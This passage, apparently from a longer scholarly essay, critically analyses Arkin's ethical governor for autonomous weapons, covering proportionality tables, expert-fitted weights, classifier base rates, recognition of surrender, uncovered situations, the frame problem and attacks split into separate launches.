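The roboticist Noel Sharkey would say that these repairs miss the main difficulty. His 2012 paper *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce civilian harm, and the US military already has software for this called "bugsplat". In his example, the software helps to choose a bomb that kills only 50 of the 200 children in a school near the target. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. That requires weighing the children's deaths against the military gain, and judging whether the strike might set back the campaign by turning local people against the army. Sharkey regards this as a qualitative and subjective decision that only an accountable human commander should make.

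His distinction fits the prototype well. The search over weapons and release positions addresses the easy problem, but for the hard one the group has only a table of made-up values. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, similarly concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional. The module by Zurek and colleagues, which uses a ratio of harm to advantage, also needs someone else to supply the scores.

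But people can compare things without a common unit, as they do when they choose between a higher salary and a shorter commute. Nobody needs a unit to see that killing 200 children to destroy one lorry is excessive, or that breaking one window to stop an armoured column is acceptable. Software could get such extreme cases right. The objection is much stronger for cases in the middle, where a number in the table records somebody's decision rather than a measurement.

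A number can also look more meaningful than it is. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, a 2025 simulation study, a human operator and an AI agent jointly weigh suppressing an enemy network against civilian internet outages. In the model, the military advantage depends partly on how much authority the team has, and at one point it becomes sharply negative. Reassigning authority doesn't change the value of suppressing a network, so a lawyer couldn't use the model's figure for military advantage in the treaty test, though the simulation may still be useful for studying teamwork.

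Some writers would object even to a scale that worked. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that humans should decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict, as they do in any hard proportionality case, though he would let machines gather the information. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, report that states and experts disagree about what the law requires. A table that always agreed with reasonable commanders would be enough if the law regulates only the effects of attacks, but not if it also requires people to make the evaluations.

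Arkin could reply that the officer who fills in the table makes the evaluation beforehand. This reply works better for a warship at sea than for the convoy, where the officer doesn't know about the taxi in advance. American policy doesn't settle the matter. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement.

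### Approval thresholds

Armed forces already attach numbers to civilian deaths, which is the best reply to the objection about scales. American planners have used a "non-combatant casualty value", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapts to grade language models. Officers estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and if the estimate is above a set figure, they need approval from someone more senior. According to press reports from 2003, a strike in Iraq likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the US defence secretary's approval. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them.

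A robot that followed such a figure would not be judging whether a strike is lawful, because the figure depends only on the expected harm, while proportionality also depends on the military advantage. Suppose one strike would kill two civilians and destroy an abandoned lorry, and another would kill 40 civilians and stop a chemical attack on a city. With a threshold of 30, a junior commander could approve the first but only the defence secretary could approve the second, even though the first is probably unlawful and the second may well be lawful. In Iraq, the threshold determined who made the decision but did not work as a limit on harm, since it stopped none of the proposed strikes.

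Arkin's table is closer to the legal test in one way, since it takes the target's importance into account. It also goes further than a threshold by replacing the judgement that the threshold passes to a senior officer. Military practice therefore shows that officers can estimate civilian deaths and work with the estimates, but not that a number can settle whether the deaths are excessive.

A threshold could still be useful as an order. Commanders could let the robot attack by itself only when it expects no civilian harm, and have it refer every other case to a person. Expected harm of zero can't be excessive, so only the first column of the table would remain. Even a limit of one death would require weighing the harm against the target's value, since one death may be excessive for the abandoned lorry. In the convoy scenario, the aircraft would send an operator its pictures of the taxi and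 wait. If the enemy jammed the radio, the aircraft would hold fire, and the convoy might get away.

### Asking the experts

Another possibility is to derive the weighing from the judgements of people who know the subject. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) tried something close to this in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*. They took four principles (avoiding harm to civilians, necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success) from sources that included an American guide to the law of armed conflict and Catholic just war teaching. They then wrote a scenario for each of the six pairs of principles, with two options that each violated one principle of the pair.

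In one scenario, enemy troops have occupied a border village. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian casualties. An air strike on a base across the border would cause 5,000 casualties, nearly all among enemy soldiers. It would hurt no civilians but would damage 10 historic landmarks and 5 utilities. Participants compared the two options on a five-point scale, with "clearly preferable" at each end and "neither" in the middle. The participants were 51 military experts, 35 experts in the humanities and related fields, and 55 non-experts.

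The model gives each principle a weight, adds up the weights of the principles an option violates, and selects the option with the lower total. (The printed rule selects the higher total, presumably by mistake.) Reed and colleagues searched for the weights that best matched the experts' judgements and arrived at 1.00 for civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for the prospect of success. They measured agreement with a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, and every group scored below zero. For easier reading, the main scores below are converted into the share of judgements that match an expert's.

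| Who or what made the judgement | Agreement score | Share matching an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Model with fitted weights | −0.065 | 47% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 38% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| Model that considers only civilians | −0.378 | 31% |

Reed and colleagues conclude that the model replicates expert trade-offs and agrees with the experts better than the experts agree with one another. A model can achieve that higher agreement just by always siding with the majority. If 60% of experts prefer one option and 40% the other, such a model agrees with 60% of them, while two experts chosen at random agree 52% of the time. Reed and colleagues also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to set its weights, so the result doesn't show how it would do on new ones.

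The weights also can't be used as rates for trading civilian lives against anything else. Each option violates only one principle, so only the order of the weights affects the model's choices, and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same six answers. In the three scenarios that involve civilians, the fitted model and the civilians-only model make the same choices. The civilians-only model scores worse because it rates the options equally in the other three. This weakens Reed and colleagues' inference that harm to civilians did not overwhelm every other consideration.

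This study also defines "proportionality" differently from the treaty, by comparing the damage an action does with the damage done by the original aggression. That is why the air strike on the base violates proportionality in the study. Under the treaty, the 5,000 mostly enemy casualties would hardly count as incidental harm, but damage to the landmarks and utilities would count if they were civilian objects. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model could apply the legal test.

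The most useful finding is that the experts' judgements matched one another's barely more often than random answers did. Reed and colleagues suggest that this may be because they designed the scenarios as dilemmas, and agreement would surely be higher on everyday targeting decisions. But a commander would most want guidance on dilemmas, and in those cases a table fitted to the majority's judgements would permit attacks that a large minority of experts thought wrong.

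A designer could treat disagreement among the experts consulted as a reason to hold fire, and have the robot attack only when nearly all of them would accept the expected harm. This follows the Red Cross commentary's advice about doubtful cases and doesn't require a scale. The army would have to collect judgements on cases much closer to the clinic and the taxi than to a border war.

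## Recognising the situation

To estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, a robot has to tell who is a civilian. All four of the governor's checks rely on the robot's description of the scene. If that description is wrong, the robot can satisfy every constraint and still kill someone the law protects. Arkin's definition allows this because it applies only to "discernible" situations, meaning situations as the robot perceives them.

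### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a robot aircraft on a night patrol detects a man digging beside a road. He may be burying a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing a blocked irrigation ditch. In either case, the thermal camera shows a warm figure bent over a long tool. Let w₁ be the situation with the bomb, w₂ the situation with the ditch, and f the whole process that turns a scene into a percept, the robot's internal representation of it. If f(w₁) = f(w₂), the constraints C receive the same input in both situations, so they permit an attack in both or in neither, however well the designers have written them. Only more information can distinguish the two cases, such as a closer picture or a report from somebody who knows the farmer.

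If the robot has orders to attack anyone burying a bomb there, and no prohibition applies, there are four possible outcomes.

| What the man is doing | How the robot classes him | Response | Verdict under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying a bomb | Combatant | Attack | Ethical |
| Clearing a ditch | Combatant | Attack | Ethical |
| Burying a bomb | Noncombatant | Holds fire | Permissible |
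| Clearing a ditch | Noncombatant | Holds fire | Permissible |

In the second row, the robot kills a farmer and its response is still ethical in Arkin's sense. This is partly defensible. A controller can't use facts it doesn't have, so engineers could not build one that follows a definition based on the true situation. Human soldiers, too, normally commit no war crime under the law if they make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target.

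Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol protects anyone who is recognised, or who in the circumstances "should be recognized", as hors de combat. Arkin's definition has no equivalent of "should". If a robot's camera is too poor to show raised hands, its attack on a surrendering man can satisfy the constraints C, even though any soldier standing there would have noticed the hands. The designers could allow the robot to use force only where it can discern whatever a competent soldier would have recognised. This would add the missing minimum standard, but somebody would have to measure how well both the robot and the soldier recognise things.

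Perception can also fail even when the two scenes produce different images. The software may miss the detail that distinguishes them, or have no class for something in the scene. The scene can change after the last check, for instance when a child runs up to the man while the missile is in the air.

### What Arkin's group assumed

In 2009 Arkin and his co-authors acknowledged this dependence, calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of their research. They believed that engineers would eventually achieve it despite the confusion of battle. They designed the governor to act on target information produced by another component, but had not yet settled how to combine that information with outside intelligence.

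Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since a robot with perfect perception would still need constraints. But a successful test of the governor therefore shows very little about whether the robot would spare civilians. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues explicitly include recognising the surrendered and the wounded as part of distinction. They also plan to use simulation to record how well a weapon senses its targets, separately from its reasoning about the context and the attack. Yet their example, again the convoy between the hospital and the apartment building, begins after the aircraft has identified the convoy.

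As Boulanin and colleagues explain, autonomous weapons recognise targets by matching sensor readings to preprogrammed profiles and technical indicators. This works for tanks, because their shape and engine heat are physical properties. Convoys are also a fairly easy case. But "combatant" is a legal status, which no sensor can measure. A camera can detect a rifle or a uniform, and the designers have to decide what to infer from it. Where farmers carry rifles to guard their animals, carrying one is weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

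### Twenty combatants among a thousand people

Even a classifier with low error rates can identify more civilians than combatants as targets. In a hypothetical example, 20 of a district's 1,000 residents are combatants. The classifier detects 95% of combatants and wrongly classes 2% of civilians as combatants. It therefore correctly identifies 0.95 × 20 = 19 combatants and misidentifies 0.02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20, civilians. A person it classes as a combatant is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a combatant.

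This happens because there are 49 civilians for every combatant. Let b be the share of people who are combatants, d the share of combatants the classifier detects, and m the share of civilians it misclassifies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an identified person really is a combatant is

d × b / (d × b + m × (1 − b))

With b = 0.02, this is about 49%. If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would make 475 correct identifications and 10 false ones, and the probability would be 98%.

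The certainty λ is therefore easy to misread. If it measures only how closely a person resembles the combatants in the training pictures, it does not include b, and a person with a λ of 0.95 could be about as likely to be a civilian as a combatant. The designers need an estimate of b for the place and the hour to turn λ into a probability that the person is a combatant. A market day or an evacuation can change b within a morning.

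Raising the threshold τ reduces false identifications but makes the classifier miss more combatants. At a higher threshold, for example, it might detect 70% of combatants and misclassify 0.1% of civilians.

| Threshold | Combatants identified | Combatants missed | Civilians misidentified | Identifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 19 | 1 | About 20 | 49% |
| Higher | 14 | 6 | About 1 | 93% |

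The higher threshold protects about 19 more civilians and misses five more combatants. Those five may go on to kill people, so a commander defending the clinic could reasonably object. Arkin's definition favours the higher threshold, because under that definition failing to fire is never unethical.

The risk to civilians also grows because the robot classifies people repeatedly and needs only one false identification to fire on someone. If it reclassifies everyone hourly for a day, and its mistakes from one hour to the next are unrelated, about 980 × (1 − 0.999²⁴) = 23 civilians will be above the higher threshold at least once, compared with one in a single round.

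### Who sets the threshold

In Arkin's design, people set a threshold for each class of target before each mission. In doing so, they decide how much risk civilians should bear, even if they think of it as a technical setting. Suppose they consider killing a civilian k times as bad as letting a combatant go, and let p be the probability that the target is a combatant. The expected loss is then k × (1 − p) from attacking and p from holding fire, so attacking has the lower expected loss only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). At a threshold of 0.9, one dead civilian therefore counts as much as nine escaped combatants, and at 0.99, as much as 99.

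The commander who chooses τ may not know what λ means, because that depends on the engineers and their training data, and the engineers may know nothing about the district. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts say a single person, usually the commander, must be responsible for using the weapon, while others say that people throughout the chain of command can share the responsibility. On either view, the commander needs to know how often the classifier misidentifies civilians in places like this one.

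Separate thresholds also let the designers guard against some mistakes more than others. They might require a probability of 0.99 before the robot classes someone as a combatant, but have it hold fire once the probability that he is surrendering reaches 0.05 (both figures are invented). Arkin's group allowed thresholds to vary with the mission, which is riskier. If commanders lower the threshold for important missions, the robot will attack people it would otherwise have left alone because it was too unsure they were combatants, although the mission's importance doesn't affect whether they are civilians.

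### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The article doesn't specify how much doubt is needed. In its *Galić* judgment (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable to believe, with the information available to the attacker, that the target was a combatant. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Since 2023 the American law of war manual has also required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

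A classifier that is wrong about half the people it identifies as combatants clearly fails this test. It is less clear whether one that is right 93% of the time passes, since about one in 15 of the people it identifies is a civilian. Lawyers have avoided giving a percentage, but the robot needs one as a threshold, so whoever sets τ for combatants is interpreting Article 50. The British exception should matter less for a robot than for a soldier because the robot has no life to protect, though it might still apply when troops nearby are under fire.

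The presumption should also affect the estimate of civilian harm. Suppose the robot is certain that one man is a combatant but can't classify the five people beside him. It won't attack those five directly, because they are below the threshold, but it may kill them while attacking the man if it leaves them out of the estimate. To follow Article 50, it has to count all five as civilians.

### Surrender and wounds

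A robot that could recognise every rifle and uniform would still have trouble telling who is hors de combat. Under Article 41, a fighter is protected if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Fighters have no universal gesture for surrender. A fighter may raise his hands, wave a shirt, lay down his weapon or shout in a language the robot can't process, and any of these may be hard to detect from an aircraft at night.

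The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that the ability to recognise surrender matters more for some weapons than for others. When a missile hits seconds after launch, its targets have almost no chance to surrender, so this ability makes little difference. A machine that circles over people for hours gives them many chances to surrender, but may not recognise any attempt they make. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow also criticises the idea that "ethical" robots or human oversight would avoid the problems caused by machines' limited ability to discriminate.

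Wounds are harder still, because fighters lose their status as targets only if the injury leaves them unable to defend themselves. A man who limps but keeps shooting is a lawful target. A soldier lying still in a trench may be asleep or unconscious from a wound. The law generally permits an attack on him if he is asleep and forbids it if he is unconscious, yet the two cases could look identical in a thermal image. The cautious solution is to forbid attacks on anyone lying still, but this would also protect snipers.

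Article 41 also protects anyone who is "in the power of" the enemy, which usually means a prisoner. Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood argued in 2021 that the phrase should cover more people as machines become stronger than soldiers. A rifleman whose bullets can't damage the robot in front of him may already be in its power, in which case the robot should not attack him. On this view, each type of robot would need its own standard for who is hors de combat, and would have to assess what a person can do as well as who he is. A broad version of the argument would also protect infantry from aircraft they can't shoot down, which few armies would accept. But Umbrello and Wood have found a real difference between robots and soldiers, since a soldier often kills to avoid being killed and a robot can't have that reason.

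### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Civilians become lawful targets while they take a direct part in hostilities. Red Cross guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to harm the enemy militarily or to injure or kill protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and its objective purpose must be to support one side against the other, whatever the person's state of mind. A civilian who makes ammunition in a factory does not meet these conditions, but one who drives it to a gun that is firing does. A lorry taking the same shells to a distant warehouse might look identical from above, so the robot would need to know where the lorry is going.

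A person's protection from attack can also change over time. A farmer who lays a mine on Monday and harvests wheat on Tuesday is generally protected again on Tuesday, unless he has a lasting combat role in an armed group. However sharp Tuesday's pictures are, the robot can't use them to determine whether he is protected.

Sharkey (2012) argued that robots lack the sensors to separate combatants from civilians. He also argued that they lack a programmable definition of "civilian", since the Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He added that even with good enough sensors, robots would lack the battlefield awareness and common sense needed for these decisions. In one of his examples, fighters force children to carry empty rifles. A robot that detected the rifles perfectly would be more likely to kill the children.

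Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued in 2012 that telling fighters from civilians in a populated area often depends on attributing intentions, beliefs and emotions to people. In *Losing Humanity*, published the same year, Human Rights Watch illustrated the point with a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, while a robot might detect one person running towards it and two others with weapons.

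Since then, AI models have become good at describing what people in ordinary photographs seem to feel or intend, so the general claim that software can't do this is much weaker. The task is much harder with a grainy image of strangers, some of whom may be pretending. Software trained on peacetime photographs may also misinterpret people who behave strangely because they are afraid of the robot.

### Waiting and looking again

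Arkin's best reply is that a robot doesn't have to decide as quickly as a soldier. Since it doesn't need to protect itself, it can move closer, wait for the mother to reach her children, or hold fire until someone shoots at it. It can combine thermal, radar and ordinary images with reports from elsewhere. Under the 2009 design, a robot that is unsure of a target could try to increase its certainty. An aircraft, for example, might circle to get another angle.

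Arkin also points to human mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's instruments showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. He attributes such mistakes to people's habit of fitting new information to what they expect, and thinks software could avoid that habit.

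A second look can protect many civilians. Suppose the robot uses the lower threshold from the earlier example but attacks only people it has classed as combatants on two separate looks. If mistakes on the two looks are unrelated, it still identifies about 0.95² × 20 = 18 combatants, and the expected number of misidentified civilians falls from about 20 to 0.02² × 980 = 0.4. This is better than raising the threshold on a single look. But the mistakes are usually related, as are those of the governor and the behaviours. If the robot mistakes the farmer's spade for a weapon because of its shape, it will probably do so again a minute later, so the second look will protect very few civilians.

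Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than using the same camera twice. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a system for protecting a military camp that combines different sensors. A wide-area sensor first classifies movement roughly, as a fast vehicle or a group of people, and separate cameras then provide close-up footage for an officer.

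Long observation can also fail if the observers start from a wrong idea and everything they see seems to confirm it. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. He was an aid worker, and the suspected explosives were probably water containers. The drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other things. This supports Arkin's point about human error, but a robot that can only classify people as "bomber" or "bystander" could make the same mistake without human bias.

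Waiting can also cost lives. If armed men are running towards the clinic, every extra look gives them time to reach the patients.

### Evidence from tests and battlefields

Armies rarely publish figures on how often their software mistakes civilians for fighters. Most published figures concern vehicles and equipment, which are easier to recognise than a person's legal status. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven software, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since, but the drop in snow shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough to set a threshold.

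The robot's own certainty can be just as unreliable. In 2021 the US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in pictures taken at one angle. It was right only about 25% of the time on pictures from a different sensor and angle, but it estimated its accuracy at about 90%. A weapon using that program with a threshold of 0.85 would have treated most of its mistakes as safe to act on. A threshold protects people only if λ falls when the software is likely to be wrong.

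Reports from Ukraine give more encouraging figures, but for a different task, which is hitting a chosen target. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because they no longer depended on a constant radio link. A drone that steers itself more accurately is also more likely to kill a lorry driver if its operator marks the wrong lorry.

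A white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describes what should happen when software produces an uncertain result. In its example, image-recognition software on a submarine can't classify a boat as military or civilian, and displays a warning that the user's help is needed. The boat is a fishing boat, but its harpoon has raised the software's confidence that it is military. A map of the parts of the image that influenced the result lets the user find the error. This is a sensible way to deal with doubt, but if the harpoon had raised the software's confidence further, there might have been no warning. The white paper also calls for a human to make the final decision, whereas there may be no human for Arkin's robot to consult.

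An enemy can also try to fool the software. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, described one test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). After engineers had trained a detection system on marines for several days, eight marines tried to reach it undetected. The system detected none of them. Some turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

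That kind of deception mostly makes a robot hold fire, which Arkin's definition always permits. Making a harmless object look like a target is more dangerous. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle, which it did in 82% of their photographs. They had full access to the classifier, which an enemy might not have, and newer software is much better at recognising ordinary objects. But fighters who wanted to provoke an atrocity could try similar patterns on a school bus.

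A robot may correctly recognise a gesture of surrender and still be wrong about the intention, because the surrender may be fake. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, but some fighters will do it anyway, especially if they learn that the robot holds fire as soon as they raise their hands. This risk is more acceptable for a robot than for a soldier, because the fighters can destroy only a machine if no one else is nearby. After losing a few robots, commanders may still be tempted to require stronger evidence of surrender, which would make the robots more likely to kill people who really are surrendering.

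## Situations the constraints do not cover

A robot can recognise everything in a scene correctly and still act wrongly because its designers never wrote a constraint for what it has recognised. Arkin's definition requires the constraint set C to "span" the Laws of War and the rules of engagement for every discernible situation the robot might encounter. Nallur calls a machine that meets this kind of requirement "ethically complete", meaning that it can deal ethically with all situations, not just those its designer anticipated. He doubts that rules fixed in advance can achieve this, because the designer has to decide beforehand which rules to leave out.

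Arkin's safeguard is the closed-world rule, under which the robot may not use lethal force in a situation that C does not cover. The name comes from the "closed-world assumption" in databases, under which a program treats anything the database doesn't list as false. People read train timetables this way when they conclude that there is no 3 a.m. train because none is listed. Arkin's rule likewise treats permission to kill as absent unless C grants it.

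The rule makes the word "span" hard to interpret. If C spanned every discernible situation, the rule would never apply. With the rule in place, even a tiny C yields a verdict in every situation. For example, a robot whose only order is to attack one particular tank on one particular hill must hold fire in every other situation. "Span" therefore has to mean that the verdicts are correct, or at least that C never permits an attack it should forbid.

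The prototype also has no separate test for coverage, because each of its formulas is either true or false in every situation. An order to engage enemy fighters applies to any enemy fighters the robot identifies, even if everything else in the scene is new to it. For the closed-world rule to have any further effect, the designers have to add something that can return "not covered", such as a class for unknown objects, a list of the terrain and weather they wrote the constraints for, or a measure of how much a scene differs from the training examples.

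Musandu (2014) objects that there are more situations than anyone can write programs for, so the governor would have too few constraints and would "choke" off many legitimate attacks. It would do so when an obligation is missing or when the robot recognises that its constraints don't cover the situation, but a missing prohibition would let through attacks that should be blocked.

### Three kinds of failure

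Coverage can fail in three ways, and the closed-world rule helps with only one of them.

| Failure | Example | Effect of the closed-world rule |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises that C does not cover the situation | The software finds that a vehicle matches none of its classes | The robot holds fire |
| The robot wrongly treats the situation as covered | Wedding guests fire rifles into the air, and the software classes them as fighters | None |
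| C covers the situation but gives the wrong verdict | The prohibition on attacking ambulances lists the red cross but not the red crescent | None |

The wedding has a real precedent. In July 2002 an American gunship attacked villages in the Afghan province of Uruzgan during a wedding party, and Afghan officials counted 48 dead. The American military said its aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire, while villagers said guests had been shooting in celebration. If a robot had a class for "armed group firing" and none for "celebration", its description of the scene would look complete. The closed-world rule would not apply, because it can apply only when the description shows that something is missing.

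The ambulance is a different problem because the robot has detected the red crescent and has a class for it, but none of its prohibitions mentions that class, and its orders oblige it to attack enemy vehicles. Better cameras would not protect the ambulance. Somebody has to correct the constraint by comparing it with the Geneva Conventions, which recognise both the red cross and the red crescent.

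A detector for unfamiliar scenes would flag some of the weddings. Suppose it flags 90 of every 100 uncovered situations (an invented figure). The closed-world rule would prevent an attack in those 90 and do nothing in the other 10. The designers could make the detector more sensitive, but it would then also flag ordinary scenes, and commanders would probably come under pressure to reduce the sensitivity. The detector also works best on scenes that look unusual, and a wedding in a country where many men own rifles may look ordinary.

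### A fifth feature

The aircraft in the earlier example could detect four yes-or-no features, and a missile launch was ethical in only one of the 16 situations they could describe. None of the four features recorded whether the enemy fighter was surrendering.

Adding that feature doubles the number of situations to 32. The one situation that allowed a launch becomes two, one in which the fighter is still fighting and one in which he has given up. The other 15 also split, but a launch was already unethical in all of them.

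| What the designers have written | Verdict if he keeps his rifle and walks on | Verdict if he drops it and raises his hands |
|---|---|---|
| Four features | Ethical | Ethical |
| Five features, but no constraint on surrender | Ethical | Ethical |
| Five features and a prohibition on attacking people who surrender | Ethical | Unethical |

With four features, the robot cannot tell the two men apart, so they count as one discernible situation and must receive the same verdict. A software update could therefore make an "ethical" killing unethical, even though the man, his gesture and the law have not changed. In the middle row, the failure remains, but it is now in C instead of the robot's perception.

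Surrender also cannot be captured by a single feature. Sparrow argues that a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting, intends others to notice this, and intends to make it so clear that missing it would be negligent. The signals depend on who is giving them. Tank crews usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out onto the tank or stand beside it. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while the crew gathers on deck or takes to the boats. Pilots in air combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Each signal needs its own class, and if designers leave one out, they create another situation the constraints do not cover.

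Sparrow considers giving soldiers an electronic beacon that would broadcast an agreed surrender signal, which a robot could detect far more easily than raised hands. He thinks this might work for ships, aircraft and tanks, but it is hard to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, let alone every insurgent. The robot would still have to look for raised hands unless the law stopped recognising other ways to surrender. If the law accepted only beacons, anyone whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to a robot.

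The five features also leave out time. If a man surrenders to an aircraft that cannot take prisoners, and no troops come for him, Sparrow thinks he may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable period. The aircraft would then need a record of whether he had surrendered, when he did so and whether anyone had been able to collect him. It would also need a constraint for when he picks up his rifle, since he may be moving it without intending to fight.

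### A billion situations

Every new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations, so n features give 2ⁿ situations. The last column of the table shows how many of these would count as suitable for a launch under the original four-feature rule.

| Features that matter | Situations | Situations in which the four-feature rule allows a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
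| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 67,108,864 |

A lawyer who reviewed one situation per second without a break would need about 34 years to get through the 1.07 billion situations in the last row. This overstates the work, because many combinations can't occur (such as a submarine next to a primary school) and many differences don't affect the verdict.

Nobody needs to list the situations one by one, because a short rule can cover a great many of them. With 30 features, the single prohibition "do not attack anyone who is surrendering" covers half of all situations, about 537 million. A second prohibition on another feature covers half of what remains. This is a good reply to the objection that there are too many situations for Arkin's approach to work.

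A short rule can account only for features that the designers have included. If 30 yes-or-no features matter and the robot represents only four of them, the one combination in which it may fire covers about 67 million different situations. The robot will treat them all the same, but an attack will be unlawful in some of them.

### Knowing which facts matter

Designers might try to avoid this by giving the robot thousands of features and having it work out which ones matter. Philosophers call the difficulty of working this out the *frame problem*. It began in 1969 as a technical question about how a program can represent everything an action leaves unchanged. The philosophical version is the question of how a machine can pick out the facts relevant to its decision without first examining all the others.

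*Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) applies the frame problem to Arkin's governor using a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first model pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and blows up the battery and the robot. Engineers then build a model that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this model is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third model can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still identifying the irrelevant ones.

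Klincewicz argues that an armed robot would face the same choice. If it examines every possible lethal consequence of an attack, it will never act, and if it doesn't, it will act rashly and may kill people it shouldn't. He says the governor needs "a bit of magic" to identify the relevant consequences. The governor also has a related *representation problem*, because it must connect symbols such as "civilian" to things in the world before it can reason about them.

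The governor in Arkin's prototype evaluates a fixed list of formulas and then stops, so it will not run forever. Even if it took too long, it would hold fire in the meantime, which the definition permits. It resembles Dennett's first robot because it does not account for anything its designers left off the list. The designers still have to solve the frame problem, and they have to do it in advance, for places and people they have never seen.

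It is difficult to write constraints for every situation because the relevance of one fact can depend on another. In most attacks on a lorry with a small missile, the wind direction hardly matters. If the lorry is carrying chlorine and there is a village downwind, it may matter more than anything else. A designer could add a constraint about chlorine and wind, but would have to think of that combination first. The designer would also have to foresee other cases, such as a lorry parked on the only bridge that ambulances can use.

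Klincewicz doesn't regard the problem as unsolvable. He discusses hybrid systems in which a fast network first sorts information by relevance and a slower, rule-based part then reasons about what remains. In 2015 he wrote that the more sophisticated programs of this kind did not exist yet. Today's AI models are much better at picking out relevant facts, and many would notice the bomb on the wagon at once, which weakens his objection considerably. But a model that usually notices the chlorine may still miss it in a particular case. Klincewicz adds that software able to solve the frame problem would be enormously complex, and that complex software has more bugs for hackers to exploit. That is a serious weakness in a weapon, even one that judges relevance very well.

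### Several permissible actions in a row

Arkin's definition applies to one response in one situation. He left open what to do about a series of responses that are each permissible but unacceptable together.

Suppose an aircraft finds four enemy lorries spread along a market street. The lorries have a military necessity of 2. Under the proportionality table, the aircraft may attack such targets only if the expected civilian harm is low, which in the earlier example meant no more than three deaths. The casualty figures here are invented.

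| Plan | Expected civilian deaths per launch | Verdict on each launch | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large bomb for all four lorries | 8 | Forbidden | 8 |
| One missile for each lorry | 2 | Allowed | 8 |

The governor blocks the bomb. The aircraft then fires a missile at the first lorry, and two people die. In each later cycle, the governor evaluates the next lorry without taking the earlier strikes into account, and the aircraft destroys the other three in the same way. The four strikes kill eight people and destroy four lorries, the same result the governor blocked when it would have come from one bomb. The ethical adaptor doesn't intervene either, because each strike kills as many people as the robot predicted.

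The law would be harder to get around by splitting an attack into separate launches. It applies the proportionality test to each attack, but several states, including Britain, declared when they ratified the first Additional Protocol that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. It would be odd to add up the advantage of all four launches without adding up the deaths. If eight deaths are excessive for destroying these four lorries, they are still excessive when spread over four missiles.

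An obvious repair is to limit the total expected deaths for the whole operation. At present the governor checks only that hᵢ, the expected number of deaths from launch i, is at most 3, so the expected deaths from n launches can reach 3n. It could instead require h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ 3. But then the aircraft would destroy the first lorry and stop before the second, because the total would rise to 4. Two people would have died to destroy a quarter of the convoy, which may bring very little advantage if the other three lorries can still deliver enough ammunition. In that case the aircraft should have refused the first launch too, and the governor can establish that only by checking the whole plan before anyone fires.

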